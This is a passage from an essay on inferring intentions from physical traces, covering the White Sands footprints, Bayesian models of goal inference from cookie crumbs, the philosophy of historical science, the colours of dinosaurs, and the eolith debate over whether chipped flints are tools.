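# Inferring intentions from physical traces: what archaeology, forensics and evolutionary biology teach, and what holds for AI

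## What does it take to infer an intention from a trace?

Inferring intentions from physical traces means working backwards from what past actions left behind to what the people who acted were trying to achieve. A trace is a present effect of a past event that serves as evidence of that event, such as a footprint, a stone chip or a smear of blood on a door handle. An intention is what an agent meant to bring about by acting, which may differ from what the action caused. Archaeologists and forensic investigators reason in this direction. Evolutionary biologists do something similar when they ask what a feature of a fossil or living body is for, although no one intended it. All three face the same difficulties. Different causes can leave the same trace, some traces last while others vanish, and what remains may fit rival accounts equally well.

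### From a goal to a footprint

Late in the last ice age, probably more than 10,000 years ago, someone walked north across a muddy flat in what is now White Sands National Park in New Mexico, and returned some hours later by nearly the same route. Bennett, Bustos and colleagues (2020), in *Walking in mud*, traced the two lines of prints for about 1.5 kilometres, mapped 427 prints and excavated 140. They judged from the foot size that the walker was an adolescent or a small woman. From the strides, they estimated an average speed of about 1.7 metres per second on the way out, which is fast for slippery ground. In at least three places, the prints of a small child, probably under three years old, appear beside the trackway with no trail of their own, so the walker had most likely been carrying the child and put it down briefly.

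Because the line is straight, Bennett and colleagues conclude that the walker had a definite destination in mind, but they write, "We simply do not know the reason for this journey."

Several steps connect that missing reason to the prints. The walker had a goal and, to reach it, took a particular route at a particular pace, carrying a child on the hip. These actions left traces because the mud was soft. Sediment then filled the prints and protected them. Somebody also had to find them, which is not guaranteed at White Sands, because the prints show up only when moisture in the ground gives the filling a different colour from the mud around it. An investigator works backwards through these steps and can go wrong at any of them.

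Archaeologists have organised their theory along these lines for half a century. A 1973 essay by David Clarke, summarised by Michael Shanks and Christopher Tilley in *Social Theory and Archaeology*, separated three questions: how activities deposit traces, what erosion and disturbance then do to the deposits, and how archaeologists retrieve what is left. Psychologists who study how untrained people interpret the traces in a room have arrived at a compatible division. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) write in *Traces of Our Past* that the observer has to notice that an agent was there, then reconstruct what the agent did, and then explain why.

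### The cookie-crumb model

*Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) expresses the chain as an equation. The paper uses a room drawn as a grid of squares, with one or more doors, three places a visitor might head for, and a single pile of cookie crumbs. The task is to infer which door an unseen visitor came in by and which of the three places they were heading for.

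The calculation starts from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(door, goal | scene) ∝ P(scene | door, goal) × P(door, goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability of that door and goal before anyone looked at the crumbs. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability of this scene if the visitor had used that door and pursued that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so one multiplies the two terms for every combination of door and goal, then scales the results to add up to 1.

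The likelihood is where the chain comes in. A goal does not drop crumbs. It makes a person walk somewhere, and the walking drops crumbs. Since nobody saw the walk, the calculation has to cover every walk that might have happened:

P(scene | door, goal) = sum over all paths of [ P(scene | path) × P(path | door, goal) ]

P(path | door, goal) is the chance that someone who came in by that door with that goal would take that path. Lopez-Brau and colleagues computed it step by step, from the chance of each move given the visitor's position and goal. Each step carries a penalty and reaching the goal carries a reward, so short paths are likely, equally short paths are about equally likely, and detours are very unlikely. P(scene | path) is the chance that someone on that path would leave the crumbs where they lie. It is 1 divided by the number of squares on the path if the path covers the square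 with the crumbs, and 0 otherwise.

In a small invented example, a visitor enters a room through its only door and heads for either a fridge or a desk. The fridge is two squares straight ahead of the doorway, and the desk is one square ahead and one to the right. The only shortest path to the fridge is straight ahead. Two shortest paths lead to the desk, ahead then right or right then ahead, and we can give each a probability of 1/2. Every path covers three squares, counting the doorway and the goal, so the crumbs fall on any given square of the path with probability 1/3.

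Suppose the crumbs lie on the square straight ahead of the doorway. If the visitor wanted the fridge, the likelihood of finding crumbs there is 1 × 1/3, or 1/3. If the visitor wanted the desk, only one of the two possible paths crosses that square, so the likelihood is (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 0), or 1/6. If the crumbs lie in the doorway instead, both likelihoods are 1/3, because every path starts there.

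| Where the crumbs lie | Likelihood if fridge | Likelihood if desk | Ratio, fridge to desk | Chance of fridge, from equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square ahead of the doorway | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2 | 2/3 |
| In the doorway | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Square to the right of the doorway | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column gives the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival. It measures how strongly the evidence favors one over the other. Crumbs in the doorway have a ratio of 1, so they favor neither hypothesis, however carefully anyone examines them.

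The answer depends on the prior as well as the ratio. If four visitors in five normally go to the desk, the odds in favor of the fridge start at 1 to 4. Crumbs on the square ahead double them to 1 to 2, so the desk is still the better guess.

### How well people match it

To test whether people reason this way, Lopez-Brau and colleagues showed 40 American adults 23 such rooms, each seven squares by seven, and asked them to rate every goal and every door on a slider. The average ratings correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94, where 1 is a perfect linear match (0.95 for goals alone and 0.92 for doors). People were also unsure in the rooms where the calculation gave no clear answer. A rival model that used only surface features, such as the distance from the crumbs to each goal, correlated with the ratings at 0.49. In a second experiment, 40 people drew the path they thought the visitor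 had taken, and the doors and goals of those paths correlated at 0.89 with the ratings from the first experiment.

These figures measure how well people agree with a model, not how often they are right, since no real visitor walked through the rooms. *Whodunnit?* (Wu, Brockbank and colleagues, 2024) used scenes that did have a right answer. Its 90 participants judged which of two housemates had fetched a snack or watched television, from images, sounds or both. On a scale where 100 means certain and correct and 50 means undecided, people averaged about 61 with one kind of evidence and about 69 with both. Some scenes fitted either suspect, so a perfect score was impossible, but the result is still much more modest than one might expect from a correlation of 0.94.

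The crumb model also assumes that visitors know the room perfectly and walk efficiently, that crumbs are equally likely to fall anywhere along the path, and that the list of goals is complete and known in advance. Participants knew that somebody had been there, and the instructions told them that each visitor went directly to one of the three goals. An archaeologist at White Sands starts with none of this. Even the number of walkers is uncertain. Bennett and colleagues think one person made both journeys but cannot exclude two people of nearly identical build. Lopez-Brau and colleagues tested a version of this problem, with two piles of crumbs and either one visitor or two, and the match between participants and the model fell to 0.76.

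When a visitor has something to hide, the assumption most likely to fail is that they acted efficiently. In *Leave a trace* (2025), Teo, Wu and colleagues asked 50 people to plan a walk to a shared fridge and back, and another 50 to plan to steal a housemate's snack without getting caught, knowing that they would drop crumbs somewhere on the way back. The thieves planned return routes that were about two squares longer on average, which made the crumbs a poorer guide to whose room the thief had come from. Another 100 people then acted as detectives, and those who knew that the suspects wanted to avoid incriminating themselves gave less certain verdicts than those who had no reason to suspect a trick.

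The same study gives a reason to be cautious about high correlations. A formula using only four straight-line distances matched the detectives' verdicts about as well as the full planning model did (0.95 in both groups, against 0.97 and 0.93). People who answer as if they had reconstructed an event may only have noticed whose door was nearer. Lopez-Brau and colleagues designed their rooms to prevent such shortcuts, so the failure of the surface-feature model they tested as an alternative is more informative. But they trained that model only on which goal people rated highest, whereas Teo and colleagues fitted theirs to the ratings themselves, so the two tests did not give the simple explanation an equal chance.

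However people actually infer intentions, the equation is still useful for showing that the inference requires some knowledge of how agents pursue goals and how actions leave physical traces. Some AI systems, such as the one in *AutoToM* (2025), apply the same kind of calculation to behaviour they observe directly.

### Where the inference breaks down

Equifinality means that different causes or processes produce the same observable result. It can arise between goal and action, as when a visitor could cross the same square for either of two reasons, and between action and trace, as when two different actions leave the same mark. At White Sands, the left footprints of the outward journey are slightly longer and more variable than the right ones, and they show the foot slipping outwards. Bennett and colleagues suggest that the walker carried the child on the left hip, and add that most parents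 have a favoured side. An injury or a deformity could also make a gait lopsided. But they point out that the return prints don't show the same pattern, as they should if the same person made both journeys and the cause lay in the walker's body. The difference between left and right is also not statistically significant, and they allow that it could have several causes.

Bennett and colleagues lack a measured value for P(scene | path). Nobody had published data on how carrying a load across slippery mud changes the shape of a footprint, so they call for actualistic research, which means watching or staging processes today to learn what traces they leave. Forensic researchers do the same for crime scenes. The Netherlands Police Academy's *Was a trace left after a crime, or is there another explanation?* describes how researchers act out both crimes and ordinary household activities in practice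 houses to see which DNA ends up where. The need for this work has grown as laboratories have become better at analysing minute traces, because many of the traces they now find come from people and activities unrelated to the crime.

Taphonomic bias, the distortion of the record that arises because some traces are more likely than others to form, survive or be found, enters at the later links, survival and discovery. The crumb equation has no term for it, since every pile of crumbs stays put and everyone sees it. Suppose the invented room also had a cleaner who always swept the square to the right of the doorway. Only visitors to the desk cross that square, and one in six of them drops the crumbs there. Every trip to the fridge would still leave crumbs for an investigator to find, but a sixth of the trips to the desk would leave none, so anyone who counted surviving piles over many visits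 would underestimate how often people go to the desk.

An investigator who knows that someone came in, and which square the cleaner sweeps, can conclude from a bare floor that the visitor went to the desk. Missing evidence is informative to the extent that the action, had it happened, would have left something to find. Children seem to understand this. Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021), in *What happened here?*, found that children consider how hard a trace would have been to conceal when they interpret its absence. For instance, lifting an upturned cup full of rice will scatter grains, but lifting one that covers a few large stones need not leave any sign.

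Underdetermination concerns the chain as a whole. It occurs when the evidence does not decide between rival hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 even after the investigator has taken everything into account. Equifinality often leads to underdetermination, but not always, because a second trace may separate causes that the first could not. In one of the scenes that Wu and colleagues used, the snack-taker left no visible trace, and only the long run of footsteps on the soundtrack pointed to the housemate whose room was farther from the fridge. Underdetermination of that sort is temporary, since hearing the recording resolves it. It is lasting when there is reason to think that no future evidence will decide the matter. The purpose of the White Sands journey may be an example. A camp at the northern end would narrow the possibilities, but it is hard to think of a find that would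 distinguish a visit to relatives from a search for help.

### Process, function and intention

Inferring the process behind a trace means working out which events produced it. What those events were for is a separate question, and evidence that settles either question may leave the other open. Bennett and colleagues recovered a process in some detail, including the puddles that the walker may have stepped over, but only the most superficial part of the walker's intention, which was to get somewhere quickly.

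An object's function is what it is for, which is different from both the process that made it and the intention of a person using it. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner give the example of a vulture's wing bone from a German cave, about 40,000 years old, with a notch at one end and a row of evenly rounded holes. The process was somebody shaping and piercing the bone. A replica produced recognisable musical notes when someone blew into it and covered different holes, and on that evidence archaeologists call the bone a flute, which is a claim about its function. The replica gives no evidence of a particular player's intention on a particular evening, such as to mourn or to amuse a child.

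A tool's function usually comes from somebody's intention, since people make tools for a use, but the function of a biological trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Hearts are for pumping blood because animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, and nobody intended this. People find this hard to keep in mind. From infancy they associate order with an agent, and Jara-Ettinger and Schachner link that habit to the creationist argument from design, which treats the orderliness of nature as the work of a maker.

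The professions that work from traces differ in how much of this they try to recover, and archaeology has the widest scope. In *Archaeology as History*, Frieman describes it broadly as the study of human societies through their surroundings, including objects, landscapes and the marks that people's practices left on both. That scope includes processes, functions and intentions, though usually for groups and periods and only occasionally for one person on one day.

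Forensic scientists deal with single cases. *The Sydney Declaration* (Roux, Bucht et al., 2022), a statement of the field's basic principles, defines forensic science as the study of traces to understand anomalous events of public interest, such as crimes. It stresses that a case cannot be repeated like an experiment, and that investigators reason from effects back to possible causes. To reconstruct an event, it lists the questions who, what, where, when, with whom or what, and how. The list does not include "why", although a criminal court often has to decide what the accused intended.

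Evolutionary biologists reconstruct lines of descent and the processes that shaped them, and they try to say what selection favoured a particular trait for. The traits they see in a fossil come from a long history in which some variants left more descendants than others, not from a goal, so a claim about what a wing or a tooth is for is a claim about that history.

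## Do past events leave enough evidence to be recovered?

All of this work depends on past events having left evidence, and philosophers of science disagree about how much they usually leave. Carol Cleland gives the best-known optimistic answer. In *Historical Science, Experimental Science, and the Scientific Method* (2001), she defends fields such as geology and palaeontology against the complaint that a science without controlled experiments is second-rate. She argues that historical and experimental sciences use different methods because causes and effects are asymmetric in time, and that neither method is inferior.

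### Smoking guns

When a baseball goes through a bedroom window, it leaves a ball on the floor and glass on both sides of the frame. Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, points out that a few well-scattered splinters would be enough to work out what happened, and so would a different few. Anyone who wanted to hide the accident would have to remove each trace separately, whereas a single act, such as not hitting the ball, would have prevented it.

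An event leaves so many effects that many separate groups of them would each be enough, given the laws of nature, to establish that it happened. Causes rarely determine their effects this many times over. A short circuit may start a house fire, but only if there is something flammable nearby and no sprinkler. The philosopher David Lewis called this difference the asymmetry of overdetermination. Cleland (2012), in *Differences in the methodology and justification of the field sciences*, gives a geological example. Geologists are confident that a huge eruption took place at Yellowstone 2.1 million years ago, but struggle to predict the next eruption of Vesuvius.

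If most events leave this many traces, historical scientists have good reason to keep looking for more. They start with several rival explanations of something puzzling and search for what Cleland calls a smoking gun, a trace or group of traces that shows one explanation to be better than the others. In the crumb model, a smoking gun has a likelihood ratio far from 1. Evidence is a smoking gun only relative to the explanations being compared, so it can stop being one when somebody thinks of a new explanation.

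Cleland's main example is the mass extinction about 66 million years ago that wiped out all dinosaurs except birds. Before 1980, palaeontologists took several possible causes seriously, including a pandemic, climate change, a nearby supernova, volcanoes and a meteorite. Cleland (2011) writes in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* that most palaeontologists suspected nobody would ever know which was right.

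A thin layer of clay marks the extinction in rocks all over the world. The geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long it had taken to form, and his father Luis, a physicist, suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that meteoritic dust brings to Earth at a steady rate. They found about thirty times as much iridium in the clay as in the limestone above and below. Iridium is scarce in the Earth's crust but more common in the mantle and in many asteroids, so only two of the candidates could explain the excess: a meteorite, or volcanoes bringing up material from the mantle. Volcanoes were a serious possibility because India has vast lava fields of about the right age.

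The iridium alone was not enough to decide between those two explanations. Then Bohor and colleagues (1984) reported quartz grains from the same layer with crossed sets of parallel fractures, which only enormous pressure produces. Geologists knew of such grains from meteorite craters and nuclear test sites, and later fieldwork failed to show that volcanoes could make them. Together, the iridium and the quartz convinced most geologists that a meteorite 10 to 15 kilometres wide had struck the Earth.

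Cleland says the discovery of the Chicxulub crater in Mexico was not the decisive evidence, though people often treat it that way. A crater is local, and by itself it would have been hard to connect to a worldwide extinction. Because of overdetermination, the case for an impact would still have stood if the meteorite had landed in deep ocean, where the movement of the sea floor would almost certainly have destroyed the crater.

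It took longer to show that the impact killed the dinosaurs and so many other species. At first, palaeontologists could not tell from the fossils whether the species had died out within a few years of each other or over 10,000 or even 500,000 years. Closer studies found that ammonites, a group of shelled sea animals, continued right up to the boundary and then vanished. Pollen from flowering plants also stopped there and gave way to spores from ferns, which quickly colonise devastated ground. These finds convinced most palaeontologists.

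### Traces that exist and traces that anyone can read

Turner (2005), in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science*, accepts Lewis's asymmetry for the sake of argument but denies that Cleland's optimism follows from it. In his version of the broken window example, someone has since cleaned the house. Splinters still exist, perhaps at the bottom of a rubbish tip, but they don't help a person standing in the tidy bedroom work out whether a ball ever came through the window. Lewis's asymmetry requires only that traces exist, whereas a historical scientist needs traces that someone can find and interpret. Cleland acknowledges that some traces may be too small, scattered or complicated for any human to decode.

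The idea that a few traces suffice also has a problem. In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Adam Elga argues from the physics of irreversible processes that the theory Lewis built around the asymmetry fails in many ordinary cases. This is less of a problem for Cleland than for Lewis, because she allows that a few traces may make an event very probable rather than certain. Turner's objection is more serious for her, because it would stand even if every past event were overdetermined in Lewis's strict sense.

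Turner also borrows an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. A ball released anywhere on the rim of a bowl rolls back and forth and always comes to rest at the bottom, so its final position has a likelihood ratio of 1 between any two starting points. Telling them apart would take another trace, such as a scratch down one side of the bowl.

Sober and Mike Steel later proved that under certain conditions information about the past disappears at an exponential rate. An invented example shows what that means. A coin lies in a tray, and once a day somebody bumps the tray, with a 1 in 10 chance of turning the coin over. After n bumps, the probability that the coin shows the side it started on is

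1/2 + 1/2 × (0.8)^n

After one bump this probability is 0.9, so a coin showing heads favours a heads start over a tails start by 9 to 1. After five bumps the ratio is about 2, after ten about 1.24, and after twenty about 1.02. By then the coin is still intact, but the side it shows is almost no evidence of how it started.

Cleland would point out that real events leave more than one trace. Suppose a hundred coins started with the same side up, each in its own tray, and after ten bumps 55 show heads and 45 tails. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for all the coins gives nearly 9 to 1 in favour of a heads-up start. The same count after twenty bumps would give only about 1.3 to 1. How much of the past is recoverable depends on how many traces an event left and how fast the information in them decays. Turner (2015), in *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, now takes much the same view.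 He treats the extent of what we can recover as an empirical question, to be settled by studying processes such as fossilisation, and warns against general philosophical arguments for optimism or pessimism.

The same traces can also overdetermine what happened and underdetermine why. White Sands has many more footprints than are needed to show that a person walked there, but another hundred of the same kind would probably not show why. For recovering an intention, the number of traces matters less than whether any of them would have been different if the person had wanted something else.

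### Four conditions for giving up

Turner's pessimism is more limited than general doubt about the past. Nobody can disprove the suggestion that God created the world five minutes ago, complete with fossils and memories, but historical scientists have no need to worry about it. What concerns Turner is local underdetermination, a tie between two particular hypotheses that scientists might seriously consider. He sets four conditions for it:

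1. The two hypotheses are genuine rivals and cannot both be true.
2. All the evidence now available supports them equally well.
3. As far as anyone can tell, they are about equal in other respects, such as simplicity and explanatory power.
4. Background theories give some reason to think that no evidence that ever becomes available will favour one over the other.

When all four hold, Turner advises suspending judgement. He also argued that such ties are more common in historical than in experimental science, which would give experimenters an advantage after all. Experimenters who face a tie can often create new evidence by changing the conditions, but historical scientists cannot rerun the events they study.

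Cleland answered that Turner and Sober confuse degrading information with destroying it. Erosion and sediment hide craters from view, but geophysicists found the Chicxulub crater under about a kilometre of younger rock by detecting a circular anomaly in the local gravity. Evidence that seems destroyed may still exist, and investigators may only lack the instrument to detect it. This is a fair warning about craters, but it doesn't help with Sober's ball, because no instrument can detect a difference in the ball's resting place when there is none. The fourth condition is hard to apply because investigators often don't know whether the evidence is gone or they just can't detect it.

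### The colour of dinosaurs

Turner's own example of a past fact that could not be recovered was the colour of dinosaurs. When he wrote, artists chose the colours by taste and loose analogy with living animals. Palaeontologists had known of fossil feathers since 1861, but pigment seemed unlikely to survive fossilisation.

At about the time Turner was making his prediction, Jakob Vinther, a graduate student studying the ink of fossil squid, thought of looking at melanosomes, the tiny structures in which animals keep the pigment melanin. Their shape varies with the colour, so it can reveal the colour after the colour has gone. In Live Science's *What color were the dinosaurs?*, Vinther likens the ones behind ginger hair and feathers to meatballs and the others to sausages, while long thin, flat or hollow ones indicate iridescence. He recalls in The Scientist's *Debate on Dinosaur Colors Persists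 After 15 Years* that "everyone thought I was just going off on a whim". When he put a fossil bird from Denmark under an electron microscope, he saw millions of sausage shapes in its feathers, although trains running near the museum basement blurred the pictures, according to his account in Scientific American's *Fossil Pigments Reveal the True Colors of Dinosaurs*.

Vinther and colleagues published the method in 2008. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues reported that the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx* probably had chestnut to reddish-brown stripes on its tail. Li and colleagues described another, *Anchiornis*, as grey and dark with a reddish crown and long white limb feathers tipped in black.

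Discover's *What Color Were Dinosaurs?* explains that palaeontologists had already seen the structures in fossils but had mistaken them for bacteria. The evidence was available, but nobody had interpreted it correctly.

Cleland concluded that historical scientists can never rule out finding a smoking gun for any hypothesis about the past. Turner concedes that he lost the bet "in dramatic fashion", but he disputes Cleland's conclusion. One success doesn't establish that the past is generally recoverable, just as one failure wouldn't establish that it isn't. Successes also tend to raise more detailed questions. Nobody knows whether *Sinosauropteryx* hatchlings were the same colour as the adults. Dinosaurs probably had four types of colour receptor, as birds do, so they may have looked different to each other than they would to us. Turner also cites Forber and Griffith (2011) on the dinosaurs'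 extinction, who found that the data did not show whether the impact was enough by itself or whether other geological processes were also needed.

Turner still maintains that dinosaur colour met his four conditions in 2005, because the fourth requires only "some reason", and what scientists then believed about fossilisation supplied one. This defence is plausible, but it shows how weak the condition is, since a tie can count as lasting by Turner's definition and still end within five years.

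His advice to suspend judgement still looks sound. In 2005 the evidence favoured no answer about the colour of *Sinosauropteryx*, so it was reasonable not to give one. It was a mistake, though, to predict that evidence favouring an answer would never be found. Deciding whether to keep working on a question is separate from deciding what to believe about it, because it depends on a forecast about future methods that the present evidence cannot supply.

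Turner therefore distinguishes a bet that current methods will not answer a question from a bet that no future method will. For dinosaur colour, the first bet would have won, because nobody has worked out the colours with the methods of 2005, but the second failed. Some bets of the second kind still look safe to him. For example, he doubts that anyone will ever determine the exact number of tyrannosaurs alive when the meteorite struck, because so few animals become fossils. Scientists need to make such judgements to avoid wasting years on hopeless projects.

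If everyone agrees that a question about the past can't be answered, it may stay unanswered because nobody develops a method that might have answered it. That judgement is better founded when it rests on a known process that makes different pasts end in the same present, as with the ball in the bowl, than when it rests on nobody having thought of a way to find out. Fossilisation seemed to be such a process for dinosaur colour, but nobody had checked whether it destroys the melanosomes as well as the colour.

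In 2015, Turner still doubted that the colour of dinosaur skin, unlike that of feathers, could be recovered. Palaeontologists have since extended the technique to some exceptionally preserved skin. The Natural History Museum of Utah describes two plant-eaters, *Psittacosaurus* and *Borealopelta*, as darker above and lighter below, a pattern that would have helped hide them from predators.

### What makes lines of evidence independent

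The hundred coins gave more information than one coin would have because each turned over separately. If they had been glued to one board and the board had flipped, they would have given no more information than a single coin. Whenever investigators add up several pieces of evidence, they likewise risk treating linked pieces as independent.

In *Evidential Reasoning in Archaeology*, Chapman and Wylie (2016) stress that archaeologists need background knowledge, technical skill and institutions to interpret material evidence. Chapman and Wylie call this support scaffolding, and archaeologists know that parts of it may be faulty. But the evidence can still conflict with the interpretations people favor, especially when archaeologists use several methods and lines of evidence that constrain one another.

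This works only if an error in one line of evidence is unlikely to produce the same error in another. The traces should have reached the present by different physical routes, so that no single accident could have altered them all. The background knowledge used to interpret them should also come from different sources, and none of it should assume the conclusion under test. If two lines of evidence each favour a hypothesis by 5 to 1 and are independent in this way, together they favour it by 25 to 1. If the second only repeats an assumption of the first, the total is still 5 to 1.

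The early history of the "Red Lady of Paviland" illustrates the difference. In the 1820s William Buckland found a skeleton stained with red ochre in a Welsh cave, together with worked ivory. He first thought it was an excise man murdered by smugglers. He then decided from the grave goods that the skeleton was a woman's, and identified her first as a witch and later as a follower of the Roman army. Each detail made the others seem more natural, but they all depended on the same few objects and on a biblical timescale that ruled out a much older burial. By 1913 investigators had established that the skeleton was male, and later dating placed him in the Upper Palaeolithic, more than 20,000 years before the Romans. Chapman and Wylie recount that the wider recognition of such ancient humans drew on the geology of cave deposits, experiments on how stone breaks, and new ways of analysing bone. These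 fields had their own disputes, but they did not all depend on Buckland's assumptions.

Independent methods are also useful when they disagree. Carney and colleagues (2012) concluded from melanosomes that the early bird *Archaeopteryx* had black wing feathers. Manning and colleagues (2013) mapped the chemical remains of the pigment across a whole feather and found that it was lighter, with dark edges and tips. Turner explains that melanosomes give the colour only at the spot sampled. They can also mislead in ways that chemistry might not. Melanosomes shrank when McNamara and colleagues (2013) subjected feathers to high heat and pressure to imitate fossilisation. The methods are not wholly independent, though, because both use modern feathers as a guide to ancient ones. Disagreement alone doesn't show which method is wrong, and many questions have only one line of evidence.

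### Using one past event to learn about another

When few traces survive, scientists can sometimes infer one fact about the past from another. Currie's *Hot-Blooded Gluttons* gives the example of sauropods, long-necked plant-eating dinosaurs that weighed 15 to 50 tons. Palaeontologists would like to know whether sauropods generated their own body heat, as mammals and birds do, but they can't directly measure the body temperature of an extinct animal.

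The structure of sauropod bones shows that the animals grew from about 5 kilograms to some 50 tons in around 20 years, which appears to be too fast for a cold-blooded animal. But a warm-blooded sauropod would have needed a vast amount of food. A 5-ton African elephant spends 16 hours a day eating. Sander and Clauss (2008) suggested how an animal ten times heavier could have eaten enough. Sauropods did not chew, so they could swallow faster. Without heavy grinding teeth they could have small heads, and small heads made very long necks possible, which let them reach more food without moving their bodies. Their large bodies had room for a gut that could digest unchewed plants.

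Sauropods' teeth and necks are indirect evidence about their body temperature. If sauropods were warm-blooded, they must have eaten a great deal, and evidence that they could eat that much removes an objection to their having been warm-blooded. The argument depends on knowledge of how living animals grow and feed.

Currie finds the same pattern in the relation between two much older events. On the dating he uses, the Earth may have frozen over almost completely around 590 million years ago, and animal life diversified rapidly perhaps 50 million years later, in the Cambrian explosion. The ancestors of the Cambrian animals must have survived the freeze, which is a reason to think it was incomplete. *Historical geology* (Turner 2013) describes a climate simulation by Hyde and colleagues (2000) in which a belt of open water remained near the equator. The survival of life makes some such refuge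 likely but does not show where it was.

A link of this sort can pass support from one hypothesis to another only if at least one of them has evidence of its own. If the only reason to believe in warm-blooded sauropods were their appetite, and the only reason to believe in their appetite were their warm blood, the argument would be circular. Currie avoids this by citing bone growth as evidence for warm blood, and fossil dung, trackways and experiments on the food value of living relatives of Jurassic plants as evidence for appetite. The link may also be looser than it seems, because a very large cold-blooded animal loses heat slowly and can stay warm. Currie describes the evidence for warm-blooded sauropods as inconclusive so far. Anyone trying to reconstruct motives faces the same problem, since a story in which every part explains every other part can still be entirely false.

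### Asking questions the record can answer

The archaeologist Charles Perreault draws a more radical conclusion in *The Quality of the Archaeological Record* (2019). He argues that archaeologists too often ask about events that take days, years or a lifetime. Such questions suit the study of living people, but the archaeological record usually mixes together the remains of much longer periods. He thinks archaeologists should choose questions that match the record's resolution, meaning the shortest interval of time it lets them distinguish.

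Suppose a layer of soil took 200 years to build up and contains equal numbers of two kinds of knife. Every household may have used both kinds throughout, or everyone may have used the first kind for a century and then switched to the second. If the knives are thoroughly mixed in the soil, both histories leave the same layer. Digging up more of it will make the count more precise but won't show which history is correct. An archaeologist can still detect a change over a longer period by comparing this layer with one from a thousand years later.

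Some patterns are visible only at such a scale. After mass extinctions, the animals in the fossil record tend to be smaller than those before, which palaeontologists call the Lilliput effect. Turner observes that no single fossil could be the smoking gun for this effect, because it exists only across many specimens. Cleland's account is of little help with such patterns, though she never claimed that all historical research involves smoking guns. Perreault wants archaeologists to do more research on patterns of this kind.

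His advice has the same weakness as Turner's bet, since resolution depends partly on technique. The fossil record first seemed too coarse to show whether the Cretaceous extinctions were sudden, but finer studies of ammonites and pollen followed. An archaeologist who could date each knife precisely enough might likewise recover the order that was lost in the soil. Until someone can, the advice is sound, but it limits what we can learn about intentions, because people form and carry out most of their plans in far less than 200 years. White Sands is unusual in preserving two journeys made only hours apart. A mixed layer may show what people in a region tended to make over many generations, but it rarely shows what one of them was trying to do.

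## How do archaeologists tell a deliberate product from an accident?

Before archaeologists can ask what an object was meant to be, they have to establish that somebody made it. This is easy for a bone flute with a row of finger holes, but much harder for a flint with a few chips along one edge, because rivers, frost, falling rocks and animals' feet also chip flint. Archaeologists learned how hard it is from a dispute over some stones from Kent between about 1880 and 1930.

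### Eoliths

Benjamin Harrison, a village grocer, collected chipped flints from gravels high on the Kentish hills. The gravels seemed to date from the Pliocene, the epoch before the ice ages, so any tools in them would be far older than the handaxes that scholars had accepted as human work in 1859. Harrison's flints were cruder than handaxes. They had notches, points or curved edges, and he believed very early people had chosen them for their shape and trimmed them for use. The geologist Joseph Prestwich agreed and presented them to the Anthropological Institute in London in 1891. Supporters called the flints eoliths, or dawn stones.

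It was reasonable to think that eoliths were early tools, since a handaxe takes skill to make, so something simpler presumably came first, and eoliths looked the way people expected the first tools to look. But Harrison and Prestwich also divided them into types by their supposed uses. Ellen and Muthana quote a 1921 critic who thought it absurd that any creature of that age needed 17 specialised tools.

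The geologist Samuel Hazzledine Warren went to see what nature does to flint instead of trying to reason out what it could do, a contrast he draws in *Geological and Prehistoric Traps*. When a flint nodule splits, many of the pieces have one flat face and one rounded back. Warren explains in *The Study of Flint Flaking* that experiments such as dropping pebbles from a measured height show that chips come off these pieces most easily when the force runs from the flat face up the side. Almost any pressure on the edge will therefore trim it from the same side, as a person making a scraper would.

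The pressure often comes from other stones, as gravel shifts underground and the flints in it grind together. Excavators who dig carefully with small tools occasionally find two stones still touching, one of them flaked along its edge, with every chip in place. G. C. Dunning found a good example inside a lump of clay in a burial mound at Niton, on the Isle of Wight. Two flints lay face to face with about a millimetre of clay between them. Pressure had split a flake from one of them and then trimmed the flake's edge into a regular outward curve, like that of a scraper. The pieces had never separated, so nobody could have made that edge.

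In the terms of the crumb model, supporters of eoliths had assumed that the probability of a neatly trimmed edge was close to zero unless a person had trimmed it, but Warren showed that it was not. This brought the likelihood ratio much closer to 1, though it didn't prove that every eolith was natural. Britain also had no genuine human remains of anything like that age to strengthen the case for human makers.

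### Why the stones looked made

Warren also tested whether a flint's surface affects how archaeologists judge it. Freshly dug flints are dull, whereas many eoliths have a gloss that makes the chipping stand out. He crushed flints mechanically, gave them an artificial shine and showed them to experienced archaeologists. The shine influenced their judgement, though it had nothing to do with how the flints had broken.

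Ellen and Muthana studied the same question with sorting experiments in 2007 and 2008. They gave volunteers unworked stones from the Kentish deposits and specimens from Maidstone Museum labelled "eolith". The volunteers picked out certain shapes, and their cultural experience affected the patterns they recognised. Ellen and Muthana call this form selection. The volunteers also worked out what a stone might be for partly by handling it.

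This suggests how Harrison could have assembled a collection of stones that looked like tools but that nobody had made. If a collector keeps only the stones that fit the hand, his selection will make the collection look purposeful. Experiments with modern volunteers can't show that Harrison chose his stones this way, but they make it plausible, and the explanation doesn't require him to have been careless or dishonest.

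### Barnes's test

Alfred Schwartz Barnes, a professor of electrical engineering who studied stone tools as a hobby, was one of Warren's opponents. Petch's *Alfred Schwartz Barnes and Technology* describes a 1926 letter in which Barnes and the collector James Reid Moir attacked an exhibition of Warren's flint models, complaining that the models were "isolated examples" and did not represent a class. Barnes then began a long study of how flint breaks under human blows and under mechanical force. According to Warren in *The Foundations of Prehistory*, the study led Barnes to agree with Warren.

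Barnes's 1939 test answers his own complaint because it uses whole collections. When a flake comes off a stone, it leaves a scar, and Barnes measured the angle between that scar and the surface that had received the blow or pressure. A person who wants to control the break looks for an edge with an acute angle, but moving gravel strikes whatever edge is in the way. *Some criteria for recognizing stone artifacts* (Holstrom-Loving, 1994) reports his results for artefacts from four Stone Age industries and for natural stones. Angles above 90° made up no more than 25% of any artefact collection and at least 40 to 50% of every natural one.

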